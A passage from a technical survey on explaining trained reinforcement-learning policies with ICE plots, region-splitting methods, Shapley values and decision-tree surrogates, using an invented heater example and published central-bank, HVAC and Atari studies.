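If the analyst colours the curves by occupancy, all the lines of one colour drop at 19 °C and all the others at 15 °C. If the analyst coloured them by outdoor temperature, the colours would be mixed at both drops. With many features, it's quicker to split the states by each feature in turn and calculate the average variance within the two groups, weighted by group size. The hour and weather figures below are also invented.

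| Split | Thresholds in each group | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 at 19 °C, 80 at 15 °C | 3.84 |
| Weather | Cold: 60 at 19 °C, 40 at 15 °C. Mild: the same | 3.84 |
| Hour | Day: 90 at 19 °C, 10 at 15 °C. Night: 30 at 19 °C, 70 at 15 °C | 2.40 |
| Occupancy | Occupied: 120 at 19 °C. Empty: 80 at 15 °C | 0 |

Splitting on occupancy removes all the variance, which identifies occupancy as the interacting feature. The policy doesn't use the hour, but splitting on it still removes 37.5 percent of the variance because people are usually in the room during the day.

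The analyst can confirm the choice of feature by editing the states. Changing "occupied" to "empty" moves each threshold from 19 to 15 °C, while changing the hour moves none of them. This check is essential if two features always coincide in the sample, such as occupancy and the lights being on, because either would split the curves perfectly.

A split can also suggest a switch that doesn't exist. Under the heating rule with the cut-off, the indoor temperature at which the controller leaves full power is

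(200 − 2 × outdoor temperature) / 12

The threshold falls steadily, by a sixth of a degree for each degree the outdoor temperature rises. If outdoor temperatures are evenly spread, splitting them in the middle removes 75 percent of the variance in the thresholds, which looks like good evidence for separate cold-weather and mild-weather rules. A scatter plot of the thresholds against outdoor temperature would show the straight line.

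### Clustering the curves

Thresholds and slopes are convenient summaries, but many curves are too irregular for them. Britton (2019), in *VINE*, compares whole curves instead. For each plotted feature, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Group the ICE curves that have similar slopes along the grid.
2. For each group, find the single split on one feature that best separates its members from all other instances. This split becomes the group's label.
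3. Merge groups whose labels use the same feature and direction, if their split values differ by no more than 5 percent of the feature's range.

In a model of bicycle rentals, this method found the difference between working days and other days without anyone choosing to look for it. Britton also checked the labels against the H-statistic, a measure of interaction strength. Across three datasets, 60 to 66 percent of the labels used one of the three features that interacted most strongly with the plotted feature, compared with the 23 to 30 percent that would be expected if features were chosen at random.

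Slopes are a poor basis for grouping the curves of an on/off policy, for the same reason that derivative ICE plots work poorly for such policies. On a fine grid, curves that switch at 18.8 and 19 °C differ as much in their slopes as curves that switch at 15 and 19 °C. Clustering the thresholds themselves would be better.

Herbinger and colleagues criticise VINE for finding the groups first and explaining them afterwards. The analyst has to choose the number of groups, and the labels can overlap. In their simulation, VINE merged five initial groups into three, two of which still mixed curves of different shapes.

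### Searching for regions directly

Their alternative, REPID, looks for splits that make the curves within each region as similar as possible. It first subtracts from each curve its own average over the grid, so that only differences in shape remain. The variation in a region is then

R = sum over states and grid values of (centred curve − region's mean centred curve)²

REPID tries every split on every other feature, chooses the split with the smallest total R across the two resulting regions, and repeats the search inside each region. Herbinger and colleagues prove that R depends only on interactions with the plotted feature, so a strong effect that is the same in every state doesn't increase R.

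For the 200 heater states and a grid of whole degrees from 13 to 20 °C, R is 96 before any split. Splitting on the hour reduces it to 60, and splitting on occupancy reduces it to 0.

In a simulation with two known interactions, REPID first split a random forest's curves on the stronger interacting feature, which removed 83.5 percent of the variation, and then on the weaker one, which removed 14 percent. Splitting removed less of the variation on real data. For a model of survival on the Titanic, splits on sex, class, fare and port of embarkation removed only 64 percent of the variation in the curves for age. A rule based on those regions would need to include a note that 36 percent of the variation remains.

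REPID produces different regions for each plotted feature, so a rule about temperature is hard to combine with one about price. GADGET, a later method from the same group, finds one set of regions for several features by minimising their combined variation. It can use Shapley values or the local differences behind ALE curves instead of ICE curves.

This choice matters when features depend strongly on each other. Herbinger and colleagues trained neural networks on data in which the effect of one feature reversed when another crossed zero. With correlations up to 0.7 between the two features, GADGET chose the correct feature for its first split in all 30 repetitions. At a correlation of 0.9, the ALE version still did so every time, but the ICE version did so in only 70 percent of repetitions. They attribute the errors to extrapolation, so the ALE version is probably safer for a policy with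 strongly dependent features.

Both methods choose one split at a time, so they can miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose the threshold is 19 °C when exactly one of two switches is on and 15 °C otherwise, and all four switch settings are equally common. Splitting on either switch alone leaves the variance of the threshold at 4, so the search may stop before it finds the rule.

More recent work uses regions for other purposes. *GRANITE* (2026) divides the feature space to reduce disagreement between explanation methods. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) builds regions into a model that people can read, and shows that the variation within a region equals the smallest possible squared error from using a single curve there. *Model-Agnostic Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, 2022) calculates partial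 dependence within subgroups to reduce extrapolation. The ICE curves within a subgroup need not be similar, so these subgroups may not correspond to decision rules.

These methods were built for supervised models, and the tests of VINE, REPID and GADGET described here all use such models. An analyst can apply the methods to a policy, but the tests don't show how reliably the methods would recover its rules.

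GADGET's check for false interactions is harder to transfer to RL policies because, like the line-up test for ICE plots, it needs true outcomes. The check repeatedly shuffles these outcomes and retrains the model to measure how much the curves vary by chance. In a simulation without this check, GADGET also split on a feature that had no interactions of its own but was correlated with one that did.

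### Plotting two features together

Once the analyst suspects an interaction, a heat map can show both features at once. For the heater, the axes would be temperature and occupancy, and the colour would show the average output. The map would switch from on to off at 19 °C for occupied rooms and at 15 °C for empty ones.

With 200 states, 50 temperatures and two occupancy values, this plot takes 20,000 policy evaluations. A plot of two continuous features with 50 values each takes 500,000. A policy with 20 such features has 190 pairs, so plotting them all would take 95 million evaluations and leave the analyst with 190 maps to examine.

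The H-statistic can help choose pairs of features, since it measures how much a two-feature partial dependence plot differs from the sum of the two single-feature curves. But it also depends on how strongly each feature acts on its own. In one of REPID's simulations, one interaction was twice as strong as another, but the H-statistic was close to 1 for both when the features had weak effects of their own.

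A two-feature map still averages over all other features, so it can hide opposite responses that depend on a third feature. Overwriting two features is also more likely to create unrealistic states. Labels can also describe unrealistic states. In the bicycle data, for example, VINE found unusually low predicted rentals for spring days that fell between July and December. Before stating a rule, the analyst should count how many visited states meet its conditions.

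### Testing whether the rule predicts the actions

The analyst can test a rule by running the policy again and comparing its actions with the rule's. The test should use new rollouts, because other states from the original rollouts may be nearly identical to neighbouring states that suggested the rule. The *agreement* is the share of states in which the actions match. For continuous actions, the average difference between the two actions is more informative.

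If the policy keeps the heater off 90 percent of the time, a rule that never heats agrees with it 90 percent of the time. The analyst should therefore compare a rule's agreement with such a baseline, and also report agreement separately for states in which the policy heats and states in which it doesn't. Hall similarly advises always reporting a surrogate's error, because there are few guarantees that a simple model represents the complex one.

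Britton tested plots similarly, by adding up the effects shown for each feature and comparing the total with the model's prediction. VINE's curves matched the model's predictions better than partial dependence curves did on all three datasets. Each instance's own ICE curves were barely better than partial dependence on two of them. Britton suspects extrapolation is the cause, but adding the curves can also count an interaction twice, once for each feature involved. Separate rules for temperature and price therefore may not combine into a correct rule for both.

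### Testing whether the rule earns the same reward

A rule can match almost all of a policy's actions and still control the environment badly. To check for this, the analyst lets the rule choose the actions and compares its average return with the policy's, using the same starting states and random events.

Consider an invented policy that drives a car along a narrow track for 100 steps without leaving it. A rule agrees with the policy in 99 percent of these states, but each mistake puts the car off the track for good. If the mistakes are independent, the rule finishes

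0.99^100 = 0.37

or 37 percent of its runs. Over 500 steps, it would finish fewer than 1 percent. The agreement test gives no warning of what happens off the track because the policy never goes there.

The analyst can check for this problem by letting the rule choose the actions and comparing them with what the policy would do in each state reached. If agreement drops from 99 to 80 percent, the rule's mistakes are probably leading to states where it describes the policy less well. The policy may also be extrapolating in those states, so its actions aren't necessarily better than the rule's.

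A wrong action matters less in heating, since one wrong quarter-hour changes the room temperature only slightly. A rule can therefore have low agreement with the policy and still earn a similar return. Suppose the temperatures of occupied rooms are spread evenly between 18.5 and 19.5 °C, and the rule's threshold is 18.8 °C instead of the policy's 19 °C. The rule disagrees with the policy in 20 percent of those states, but following it would probably make the rooms only about 0.2 °C cooler.

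A rule that will replace the policy needs to earn similar returns. If a rule is meant to explain the policy, agreement with the policy's actions matters more, because a different strategy can earn the same reward.

### A few curves, or one training run

A handful of curves can easily suggest a rule that holds only by chance. Suppose three curves have high thresholds and three have low ones, and the state contains 20 irrelevant features, each independent and equally likely to be yes or no. The chance that at least one of these features perfectly separates the high-threshold curves from the low-threshold ones is 47 percent. A small random selection can also miss exceptions, and curves chosen because they look clear may be even less representative. The analyst should look for the rule in one set of rollouts and check it in another.

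Even a well-tested rule describes only the policy that produced the curves. Another training run could produce a policy that follows a different rule and earns the same return. For example, if the simulated office is always occupied from eight to six, one policy might use occupancy to decide when to heat, and another might use the hour. The two would behave identically during training, but on a public holiday the second would heat an empty office to 19 °C.

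A claim that an algorithm learns to save energy in empty rooms therefore needs evidence from several training runs. The analyst should report how many runs produced the rule and how much the thresholds varied.

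## What have studies of trained policies learned from such plots?

Published plots of trained policies labelled as ICE plots appear to be very rare, and none of the studies below contains one. Researchers have instead drawn similar plots: partial dependence surfaces, heat maps that vary two features while holding the others at chosen values, and scatter plots of actions over many states. The most detailed examples come from artificial central banks, whose policies have a few inputs and one output, the interest rate.

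Economists often describe central banks with a rule that John Taylor proposed in 1993:

interest rate = 1 + 1.5 × inflation + 0.5 × output gap

All quantities are in percent. The *output gap* is the difference between a country's actual output and the level it could sustain, so it is negative in a recession and positive in a boom. Under the Taylor rule, every ICE curve for inflation is a straight line with a slope of 1.5. A trained neural network can respond to inflation differently in a boom than in a recession, and the plots are meant to show how.

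### Rules that need no plot

Hinterlang and Tänzer (2021), in *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning*, trained six such policies with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient, an algorithm for policies that choose a number without randomness. Each quarter, the agent received the current inflation rate and output gap, and in some versions the previous quarter's values. It then set the interest rate, which could not go below zero. The reward fell as the squared distances of inflation from 2 percent and of the output gap from zero increased.

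The environment was a simulated economy, estimated from US data for 1987 to 2007. One version used linear equations and the other used small neural networks. Four of the six policies were also linear wherever the rate was above zero, and the paper lists their coefficients. Anyone can therefore calculate exact ICE curves for these trained policies, although the paper doesn't draw them. These are the two linear rules that include the previous quarter:

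Trained in the linear economy: rate = 0.25 + 2.30 × inflation + 0.69 × previous inflation + 1.75 × gap − 1.14 × previous gap

Trained in the neural-network economy: rate = 0.24 + 0.66 × inflation + 1.05 × previous inflation + 0.15 × gap + 0.79 × previous gap

As with the earlier policy that had memory, an analyst can change only the latest reading, as in an ordinary ICE curve, or change both readings together. The table gives the slope of each curve, in percentage points of the interest rate per percentage point of the feature.

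| Edit | Linear economy | Neural-network economy |
|---|---|---|
| Latest inflation only | 2.30 | 0.66 |
| Both inflation readings | 2.99 | 1.71 |
| Latest output gap only | 1.75 | 0.15 |
| Both output gap readings | 0.61 | 0.94 |

Of the four linear policies, the second responds most strongly to a lasting output gap, but most of its response comes a quarter late. An analyst who drew only ordinary ICE curves might conclude that this policy almost ignores the gap, because the slope is 0.15.

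The difference matters in a recession. Suppose inflation stays at 2 percent while the output gap drops from 0 to −2 and remains there. The rules then give these interest rates:

| Policy trained in | Before the drop | First quarter at −2 | Second quarter at −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear economy | 6.23 | 2.73 | 5.01 |
| Neural-network economy | 3.66 | 3.36 | 1.78 |

The first policy cuts the rate sharply and then reverses about two thirds of the cut. The second hardly moves at first and makes most of its cut a quarter later. (In a rollout, inflation would change as well, so this is only an illustration of the rules.)

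Hinterlang and Tänzer saw a sign of the first pattern when they simulated 1987 to 2007. The interest rate was less smooth under the policy that used the previous quarter's readings than under the one that didn't. They suggested this was because the two output gap coefficients have opposite signs, and the slopes in the table support that explanation.

### A surface that contains every ICE curve

The other two policies were nonlinear networks trained in the neural-network economy. One had a single hidden layer of ten units and took only current inflation and the current output gap as inputs. Hinterlang and Tänzer plot this policy as a partial dependence surface, with inflation and the output gap on the horizontal axes and the interest rate as the height.

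This policy has only two inputs, inflation and the output gap, so the surface shows the whole policy without any averaging. The slice at an output gap of zero is the ICE curve for inflation in any quarter with that gap. The surface contains every other possible ICE curve for this policy too.

In the cut where the output gap is zero, the nonlinear policy sets an interest rate of zero when inflation is zero and 3.9 percent when inflation is at its 2 percent target. The rate therefore rises by an average of about 1.95 percentage points for each percentage point of inflation, compared with 1.35 for the linear policy given the same inputs in the same economy. When inflation is below zero, the nonlinear policy sets a rate of zero whatever the output gap.

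Surprisingly, when inflation is above target, the policy sets a lower interest rate in a boom, when the output gap is positive, than when the gap is zero. The Taylor rule would set a higher rate in the boom.

The paper's appendix also shows the average curve for each feature. The curve for the output gap is almost symmetric around zero, so the average rate falls in booms as well as in recessions. But the average includes the flat curves from negative inflation. If it covers the plotted range of inflation, from −2 to 5 percent, two sevenths of the curves are flat at zero, and a drop of one point in all the others would lower the average by only 0.71 points.

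The average curve for inflation has a similar problem. Its vertical axis ends at 3.5 percent, although the policy sets 3.9 percent when inflation is on target and the output gap is closed. Including deep recessions in the average lowers the curve.

Hinterlang and Tänzer note that these averages, unlike Friedman's partial dependence, treat every combination of inputs as equally likely. A deep recession with high inflation therefore counts as much as an ordinary quarter.

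### Is the response to a boom real?

Hinterlang and Tänzer themselves give a reason to doubt the low rates. In their data, inflation never exceeded 4.2 percent and the output gap never exceeded 2.4 percent, so training may not have included the combinations that produce those rates. They add that a successful policy might keep the economy away from such extremes. The far corner of the surface would then be extrapolation.

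The centre of the surface may not be well tested either. Each training episode ended as soon as inflation was within 0.3 points of its target and the output gap was within 0.3 points of zero. The agent therefore made few decisions from those states, unless an episode started there, even though a successful central bank would want to stay in them.

The second nonlinear policy also received the previous quarter's readings. To plot it, Hinterlang and Tänzer set the current and previous values equal, so the surface shows the effect of changing them together and does not consist of ordinary ICE curves. With inflation around 4 percent and a positive output gap, the rate levels off at about 5.5 percent instead of falling. They conclude from the two surfaces that once the output gap is large enough, it is optimal not to raise the rate as the gap grows.

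This evidence is weaker than it seems because the surfaces differ in whether the rate falls or levels off, and each shows one agent selected from many candidates. Repeating the training runs would show whether the drop recurs.

In the simulation of 1987 to 2007, the two-input nonlinear policy had a loss of 1.04, compared with 1.18 for its linear counterpart and 1.91 for what actually happened. The central bank's loss was the average of two squared deviations, one for inflation and one for the output gap. A policy can achieve that result without ever using the part of the surface that describes an extreme boom, so the result doesn't show whether the drop there is sound. One could test the drop by replacing it with a level section and running the simulation again. If the loss stays the same, the drop doesn't matter in that simulation.

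Even a drop that appeared in every run might reflect a peculiarity of the simulated economy. Hinterlang and Tänzer drew partial dependence plots of the supervised networks that simulate the economy. When the output gap is negative, raising the interest rate increases inflation in this simulation, the reverse of what they expected. Lower rates also raise output there, so a rate cut in a recession with high inflation helps with both inflation and output.

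The Taylor rule performs badly in the neural-network economy, where its loss is 7.36, compared with 1.96 in the linear one. A policy trained in the neural-network economy is therefore likely to cut rates in recessions partly because of this relationship. Its response curves would look the same whether or not the relationship exists in the real economy.

Flak's later work describes the 2024 version of Hinterlang and Tänzer's paper as deriving piecewise linear rules. The surfaces discussed here are from 2021.

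### Checking a plot against the right answer

With most trained policies, nobody knows what the curve should look like. Flak (2025), in *Teaching an Artificial Central Bank to Conduct Monetary Policy*, first used an economy simple enough to have a known solution. In it, the public expects inflation to return to 2 percent as long as it is close to 2 percent. The further inflation strays, the more people expect it to persist. If the central bank cares only about inflation, the best rule is

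interest rate = neutral rate + c × (inflation − 2)

c = 3.5 × (1 − e^(−k × distance of inflation from 2))

The positive constant *k* sets how quickly expectations change. The response *c* is zero at the target and approaches 3.5 far from it, so the central bank should mostly ignore small deviations and react strongly to large ones.

Flak trained a neural network with Proximal Policy Optimization and plotted 3,000 of its decisions from the simulation against inflation. This is a scatter plot of visited states, not an ICE plot, but the best rate here depends only on inflation, so the formula for it can be drawn on the same axes. The points lay close to the formula's curve. The policy was fairly passive near 2 percent inflation and reacted more forcefully above about 6 percent or below about −2 percent.

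This is good evidence that training can produce a policy with the right shape and that a plot can reveal it. But the losses would have been poor evidence of the shape. Inflation typically deviated from its target by 2.47 percentage points under the best rule, 2.48 under the trained policy and 2.54 under a straight-line rule with a slope of 1.5. The straight-line rule's deviations were only 2.7 percent larger than the minimum, even though its response is wrong almost everywhere.

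In an even simpler test, Flak trained a policy with a single weight in a linear economy where the correct weight was 1.5. The weight came close after about 10 million decisions but kept fluctuating, while the loss stayed roughly 0.1 to 0.5 percent above the minimum. A small difference in slope between two trained policies may therefore mean only that training stopped at different times. A poor starting point can have a much larger effect. One run that started with a weight of −1 still had no sensible policy after 50 million decisions.

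### Heat maps with past interest rates held fixed

Flak's main simulation is more realistic. The central bank has to limit inflation, the output gap and changes in the interest rate, which can't go below zero. The *natural rate*, the interest rate that would neither stimulate nor slow the economy, drifts over time. The policy that Flak interprets receives inflation, the output gap and the last two interest rates, but not the natural rate.

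Flak drew two heat maps of this policy. Each covers a grid of inflation and output gaps, with colour showing the interest rate the policy would choose. In one map, both past interest rates are 0 percent, and in the other both are 5.25 percent, the Federal Reserve's rate for most of 2024.

This is a sweep from a reference state. It isn't partial dependence, because Flak didn't average anything, and it isn't an ICE plot, because Flak chose the past rates instead of taking them from sampled states. However, each row of a map matches the ICE curve for a state with those past rates. A full ICE plot would add curves for the many states in which the last two rates differed, such as those in the middle of a series of cuts.

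Contour lines on the maps join points where the policy chooses the same rate. The output gap is on the vertical axis, so a flat contour means that the output gap affects the chosen rate more than inflation does. The policy's contours are much flatter than the Taylor rule's, especially when inflation is low.

The most striking result is on the map with past rates of zero, where the policy keeps the rate at zero until inflation reaches about 6 percent if the output gap is −2 percent. At that gap, the original Taylor rule sets the rate at 1.5 times inflation, which is 9 percent when inflation is 6 percent.

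Some of this reluctance probably comes from the penalty for changing the rate, since both past rates on this map are zero. The map also doesn't show how often the combination occurs. Flak reports that the simulation spends about 8 percent of its time in crises where the output gap stays below −2 percent for at least a year, but that figure doesn't show how often inflation is also at 6 percent and past rates are at zero.

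A rollout gives some independent support for the map. Flak ran the trained policy and the Taylor rule for 75 quarters with the same random shocks. As in the map, the trained policy quickly cut the rate to zero when the output gap became unusually negative, and it kept the rate there until output had largely recovered.

In the same rollout, the output gap averaged −1.1 percent under the trained policy, compared with −0.7 percent under the Taylor rule, and inflation averaged 2.6 percent instead of 3.0 percent. Flak suggests that the policy holds the economy slightly below its potential as insurance against bursts of inflation. A heat map could not show this effect, because it results from many decisions. The explanation is a hypothesis that would need testing on other episodes, since Flak chose this one for its pronounced inflation outbreaks.

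The maps also revealed a practical weakness in the policy, because their contours are so close together that small changes in the data can produce large changes in the rate. For the four quarters of 2024, the policy recommended an adjustment of about 1.5 percentage points, while Flak considers more than 0.5 inappropriate given the Federal Reserve's past choices. Flak suggests that a heavier penalty for changing rates would spread the contours out, and cautions that the maps assume real data resemble the simulation.

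### What the performance figures add

The paper's main result is that the trained policies reduce expected losses by 10 to 50 percent compared with standard Taylor rules. The gain depends heavily on how nonlinear the simulated economy is. In the main simulation, a policy with one past rate instead of two had an 11 percent lower loss than the original Taylor rule. Its loss was 49 percent lower when expectations responded more strongly to missed targets, and no lower when the economy was linear.

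Tuning the Taylor rule's two coefficients to the main simulation reduced the advantage to about 6 percent. Adding the second past rate, as in the policy shown in the heat maps, lowered the trained policy's loss by a further 7 percent.

These results suggest that the curved response is useful in the simulated economy, because the advantage grows with the nonlinearity and disappears without it. They don't show which bend in the curve produces the gain.

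Flak also gave the policy real-time US data from 1965 to 2020. Its recommendations had a correlation of 0.87 with the Federal Reserve's actual rates, compared with 0.77 for the Taylor rule. But the correlation fell below the Taylor rule's when the policy received output gap estimates whose average and spread differed markedly from those in the simulation. Flak takes this as a sign that the policy has overfitted to the simulator. ICE curves drawn from historical quarters could therefore also look quite different depending on the choice of output gap data.

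### Two artificial central banks disagree

The policies in the two studies respond to a boom in nearly opposite ways. Hinterlang and Tänzer's two-input policy lowers the interest rate when the economy is overheating and inflation is above target. Flak's policy recommended much higher rates than the Federal Reserve chose in the late 1990s. Flak attributes this to large output gaps and the policy's strong response to an overheating economy.

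The studies differ in their simulated economies, rewards, inputs and training algorithms, so we can't tell which difference explains their contrasting results. But because the results differ, we can't make the general claim that reinforcement learning has discovered how central banks should respond to booms.

An ICE plot could show more precisely where the two policies disagree. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* suggests comparing models by drawing ICE plots for each, and adds that plots on data outside the training sample could be valuable. An analyst could give each policy the inputs it needs from the same US quarters and vary only the output gap. Dots for the actual quarters would show whether the policies disagree in situations the United States has experienced or only in the corners of the grid.

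### Outside central banking

The study closest to the office example is the heating study mentioned at the start, *Methodology for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Model for HVAC Energy Control* (Kotevska and colleagues, 2020). The researchers tested their approach in a real house in Knoxville, Tennessee. They used interpretability tools and systematically explored the agent's inputs to explain its decisions under different circumstances. Experts in the field discussed and confirmed the explanations.

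This study isn't clear evidence about ICE plots, because systematic exploration of the inputs doesn't have to mean one curve per state. The experts' agreement shows that people who understand heating found the explanations plausible. This is useful because an expert might notice a response that makes no physical sense, but an expert can also accept a sensible explanation of a policy that actually works differently. A stronger check would be to have the experts use the explanation to predict the agent's next decisions before seeing them.

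*Precise atom manipulation through deep reinforcement learning* (2022) comes closer to plotting a response curve. In this study, an agent moves a single atom across a surface with the tip of a microscope. Its actions include the tip's start and end positions, the voltage (called the bias) and the electrical conductance. To see what the agent had learned, the researchers placed the atom at the origin, drew 1,000 random target positions from the training range, and plotted the agent's actions.

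Both coordinates of the target vary at once, so this is a scatter plot over sampled states rather than an ICE plot. It still showed that the agent's overshoot grew with the distance to the target, whereas the researchers' own method moved the tip a constant 0.1 nanometres beyond the target. The agent also tended to choose high voltage and conductance. Training records showed that both increased over time, which supports that part of the interpretation.

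The researchers plotted both average and randomly drawn actions, so the plot also shows how much each action varies under the policy. The starting position of the tip, the voltage and the conductance depended weakly on the target's coordinates, and these patterns were harder to interpret. ICE curves for one coordinate might show whether these trends are weak for every target or whether opposite responses cancel out.

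*Using Part-based Representations for Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) searches for the inputs that most favour each action of an agent that balances a pole by moving forward or backward. An optimiser started with every input at 0.5 and changed them all to make one action as probable as possible. The pole's angle went to its maximum of 1 for the forward action and close to 0 for the backward action.

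This shows which way the angle pushes the decision, and that direction makes sense for balancing. But the result is only an end point, whereas an ICE curve for the angle would also show where the policy switches from backward to forward, and whether the switching point depends on how fast the pole is falling. The optimised inputs may also be unrealistic, because the agent has probably already failed to balance the pole by the time it reaches its maximum angle.

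It is unclear how far any of these findings would apply to another agent for the same task. In *Climate Change Policy Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents trained on the same simulated climate and economy used its features in enormously different ways, judging by their SHAP values.

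## When do Shapley values, decision trees or counterfactuals explain a policy better?

Shapley values are better than ICE plots for finding how much each feature contributed to an action, decision trees for finding a short rule that imitates the policy, and counterfactuals for finding what would have changed its decision. The table compares the four methods on the invented steering policy. In the example, the car is in forward gear and points 10 degrees too far left, so the policy steers 5 degrees to the right.

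| Method | Question | Answer for this state |
|---|---|---|
| ICE curve | How would the steering change with a different heading error? | It moves 0.5 degrees further right for each extra degree to the left |
| Shapley values | How much did each feature contribute to the action? | −2.5 degrees from the heading error, −2.5 from the gear |
| Tree surrogate | What compact rule imitates the policy? | Going forward, steer against the error; in reverse, steer with it |
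| Counterfactual | What smallest change would make the policy steer left? | Put the car in reverse, or point it to the right of its course |

### Shapley values for one action

Shapley values divide the difference between the policy's action in a given state and its average action among the state's features. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. The analyst reveals the features one at a time and records how much the average action changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is the change recorded when that feature is revealed, averaged over all possible orders.

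Suppose the two gears are equally common, heading errors are symmetric around zero, and gear and error are independent. The averages are then:

| What is known | Average steering angle |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Heading error is 10 degrees | 0 |
| Car is in forward gear | 0 |
| Both | −5 |

If the analyst reveals the heading error first, the average stays at 0, and revealing the gear then changes it by −5. In the opposite order, the gear changes nothing and the heading error changes the average by −5. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a Shapley value of −2.5 degrees.

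This split is fair under the rules that define Shapley values. The two scores add up to the full difference of −5, and features with equal contributions get equal scores. But the scores don't show that the car would steer left in reverse. The heading error contributes nothing when revealed first for the same reason that its partial dependence curve is flat.

The scores also depend on the mix of states. If 75 percent of the states were in forward gear, the heading error would get −3.75 and the gear −1.25, although the policy, the state being explained and its ICE curve would stay the same.

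Shapley values from many states are more informative. The heading error's Shapley value is −0.25 times the error in forward gear and +0.25 times the error in reverse. Plotted against the heading error, these values form the same X shape as the ICE plot, with half the slope.

### Averages over states the agent visits

To calculate the average action when only some features are known, the analyst has to fill in the others. Drawing them independently can create unrealistic states, as ICE plots do. *On-manifold* Shapley values, which Beechey, Smith and Şimşek applied to reinforcement learning in 2023, use only states that the agent visits. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, give the definition for a deterministic policy:

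average action = sum over states s′ of p(s′ | known features) × policy(s′)

Here p is the probability that the agent, following its policy, is in state s′ given the features already revealed.

The choice matters for the earlier policy with two successive readings, x and y, whose action is x + 10 × (x − y)². In visited states the readings are always equal and spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average action is 0.5. When both readings are 1, the action is 1, which is 0.5 above average. Each reading determines the other, so the on-manifold method splits this difference equally and gives each reading 0.25.

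If the analyst draws the readings independently, the average action is 2.17, and the scores are −0.33 for the latest reading and −0.83 for the previous one. These scores make high readings appear to lower the action, although the action rises with the readings in every rollout.

On-manifold values have the opposite weakness, since they can give a nonzero score to an input the policy ignores. If the policy returned the latest reading, the previous reading would still get a score of 0.25, although its ICE curves would be flat.

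Calculating Shapley values exactly requires an average for every subset of features. The office controller's four features have 16 subsets, but 16 features have 65,536. The on-manifold version also requires an estimate of which feature values occur together.

### Turning Shapley values into an equation

Li and colleagues argue that Shapley values can build trust but don't let people reproduce or predict an agent's behaviour, because each set of values explains only one state. Their method, SILVER, uses the values to build a simple policy:

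1. Run the trained policy and calculate the Shapley values of each sampled state.
2. Group these lists of values into as many clusters as there are actions.
3. Find boundary points, which are about equally far from the centres of two clusters.
4. Look up the states that produced the boundary points and fit a linear equation to them.
5. Choose actions according to which side of the equation's boundary a state is on.

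They tested SILVER on agents trained with three algorithms: Deep Q-Network (DQN), Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C). In CartPole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole, all three equations earned the maximum reward of 500 over 10 episodes. The equation for the DQN agent is to push left if

−0.5 × cart position − 0.687 × cart velocity − 1.09 × pole angle − angular velocity − 0.018 > 0

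and to push right otherwise.

We can read ICE curves directly from this equation. If the cart is centred and still and the pole isn't rotating, the action switches from left to right at a pole angle of −0.017 radians, about 1 degree left of vertical. If the pole is rotating to the right at 0.1 radians per second, the switch moves to about 6 degrees left of vertical. But these are the surrogate's ICE curves, and the network's could differ.

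A short equation is also easy to check by hand, and two of SILVER's equations for MountainCar look wrong. In this task, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley until it can climb the hill on the right. The equation for the PPO agent pushes left if

0.35 × position − velocity − 0.3 > 0

In the standard task, position ranges from −1.2 to 0.6 and velocity from −0.07 to 0.07. The left-hand side therefore never exceeds −0.02, so the car would always push right and never climb the hill. The A2C equation has the same problem. Yet Li and colleagues report that both equations outperformed the original networks. The equations may apply to rescaled features, or the printed coefficients may be wrong.

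### Surrogates for games with many actions

SILVER assumes that states with similar Shapley values lead to the same action, an assumption that becomes unreliable when there are many actions. Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, kept the boundary points but ran the trained policy on each one to get its action. They tested this on the Atari games MsPacman, which has 9 actions, and RoadRunner, which has 18. A neural network first compressed the game images into 16 numbers, which served as the features.

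The method finds one boundary point for each pair of actions, so the surrogates had only 36 training points in MsPacman and 153 in RoadRunner. Decision trees generally performed best and linear regression worst. In MsPacman, the tree for the PPO agent scored slightly higher than the agent.

A later version, *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), drops the boundary points and trains surrogates on all the states that each policy visited, labelled with the policy's own actions. Shapley values still describe which features matter, but they no longer affect the surrogate. The table gives each surrogate's return as a percentage of the original policy's. It omits the A2C agents in the Atari games because they always chose the same action, which any surrogate can copy.

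| Task and agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| MsPacman, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1471.0 |

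Linear regression fails because it predicts the action's number and rounds it. These numbers are only labels, so a prediction halfway between 3 and 9 becomes action 6, which may be unrelated to actions 3 and 9. Shapley values and ICE curves have the same problem if they use action numbers instead of the probability or logit of one action.

The most extreme percentages come from LunarLander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft. The A2C and DQN agents were weaker there than the PPO agent, and a low original return makes any difference look larger as a percentage.

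For the DQN agent in LunarLander, the tree agreed with the policy in 78 percent of states and logistic regression in 73 percent, but logistic regression's return was more than four times the tree's and almost twice that of the policy it was supposed to imitate. Logistic regression would be a better controller than the tree, but as an explanation of the original agent, it gives the wrong action in more than a quarter of states.

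### When a tree is easy to read

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features and ends with an action. It suits the on/off heater because one test of occupancy and one of temperature reproduce the whole policy, which is a shorter description than any ICE plot could give.

Decision trees are less suitable for gradual responses because they can only approximate a slope with steps. The steering policy takes two lines to write, but its angle ranges from −10 to 10 degrees in each gear, so a tree would need 10 steps per gear, or 20 final answers in total, to stay within 1 degree of it.

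A tree that performs well can be too large to read. The ReShap paper shows trees cut to three levels for readability, but Qian and colleagues measured the returns and agreement of the full trees, so the results don't show how well the readable versions imitate the policies. To support an explanation, the analyst should test the tree that people will read.

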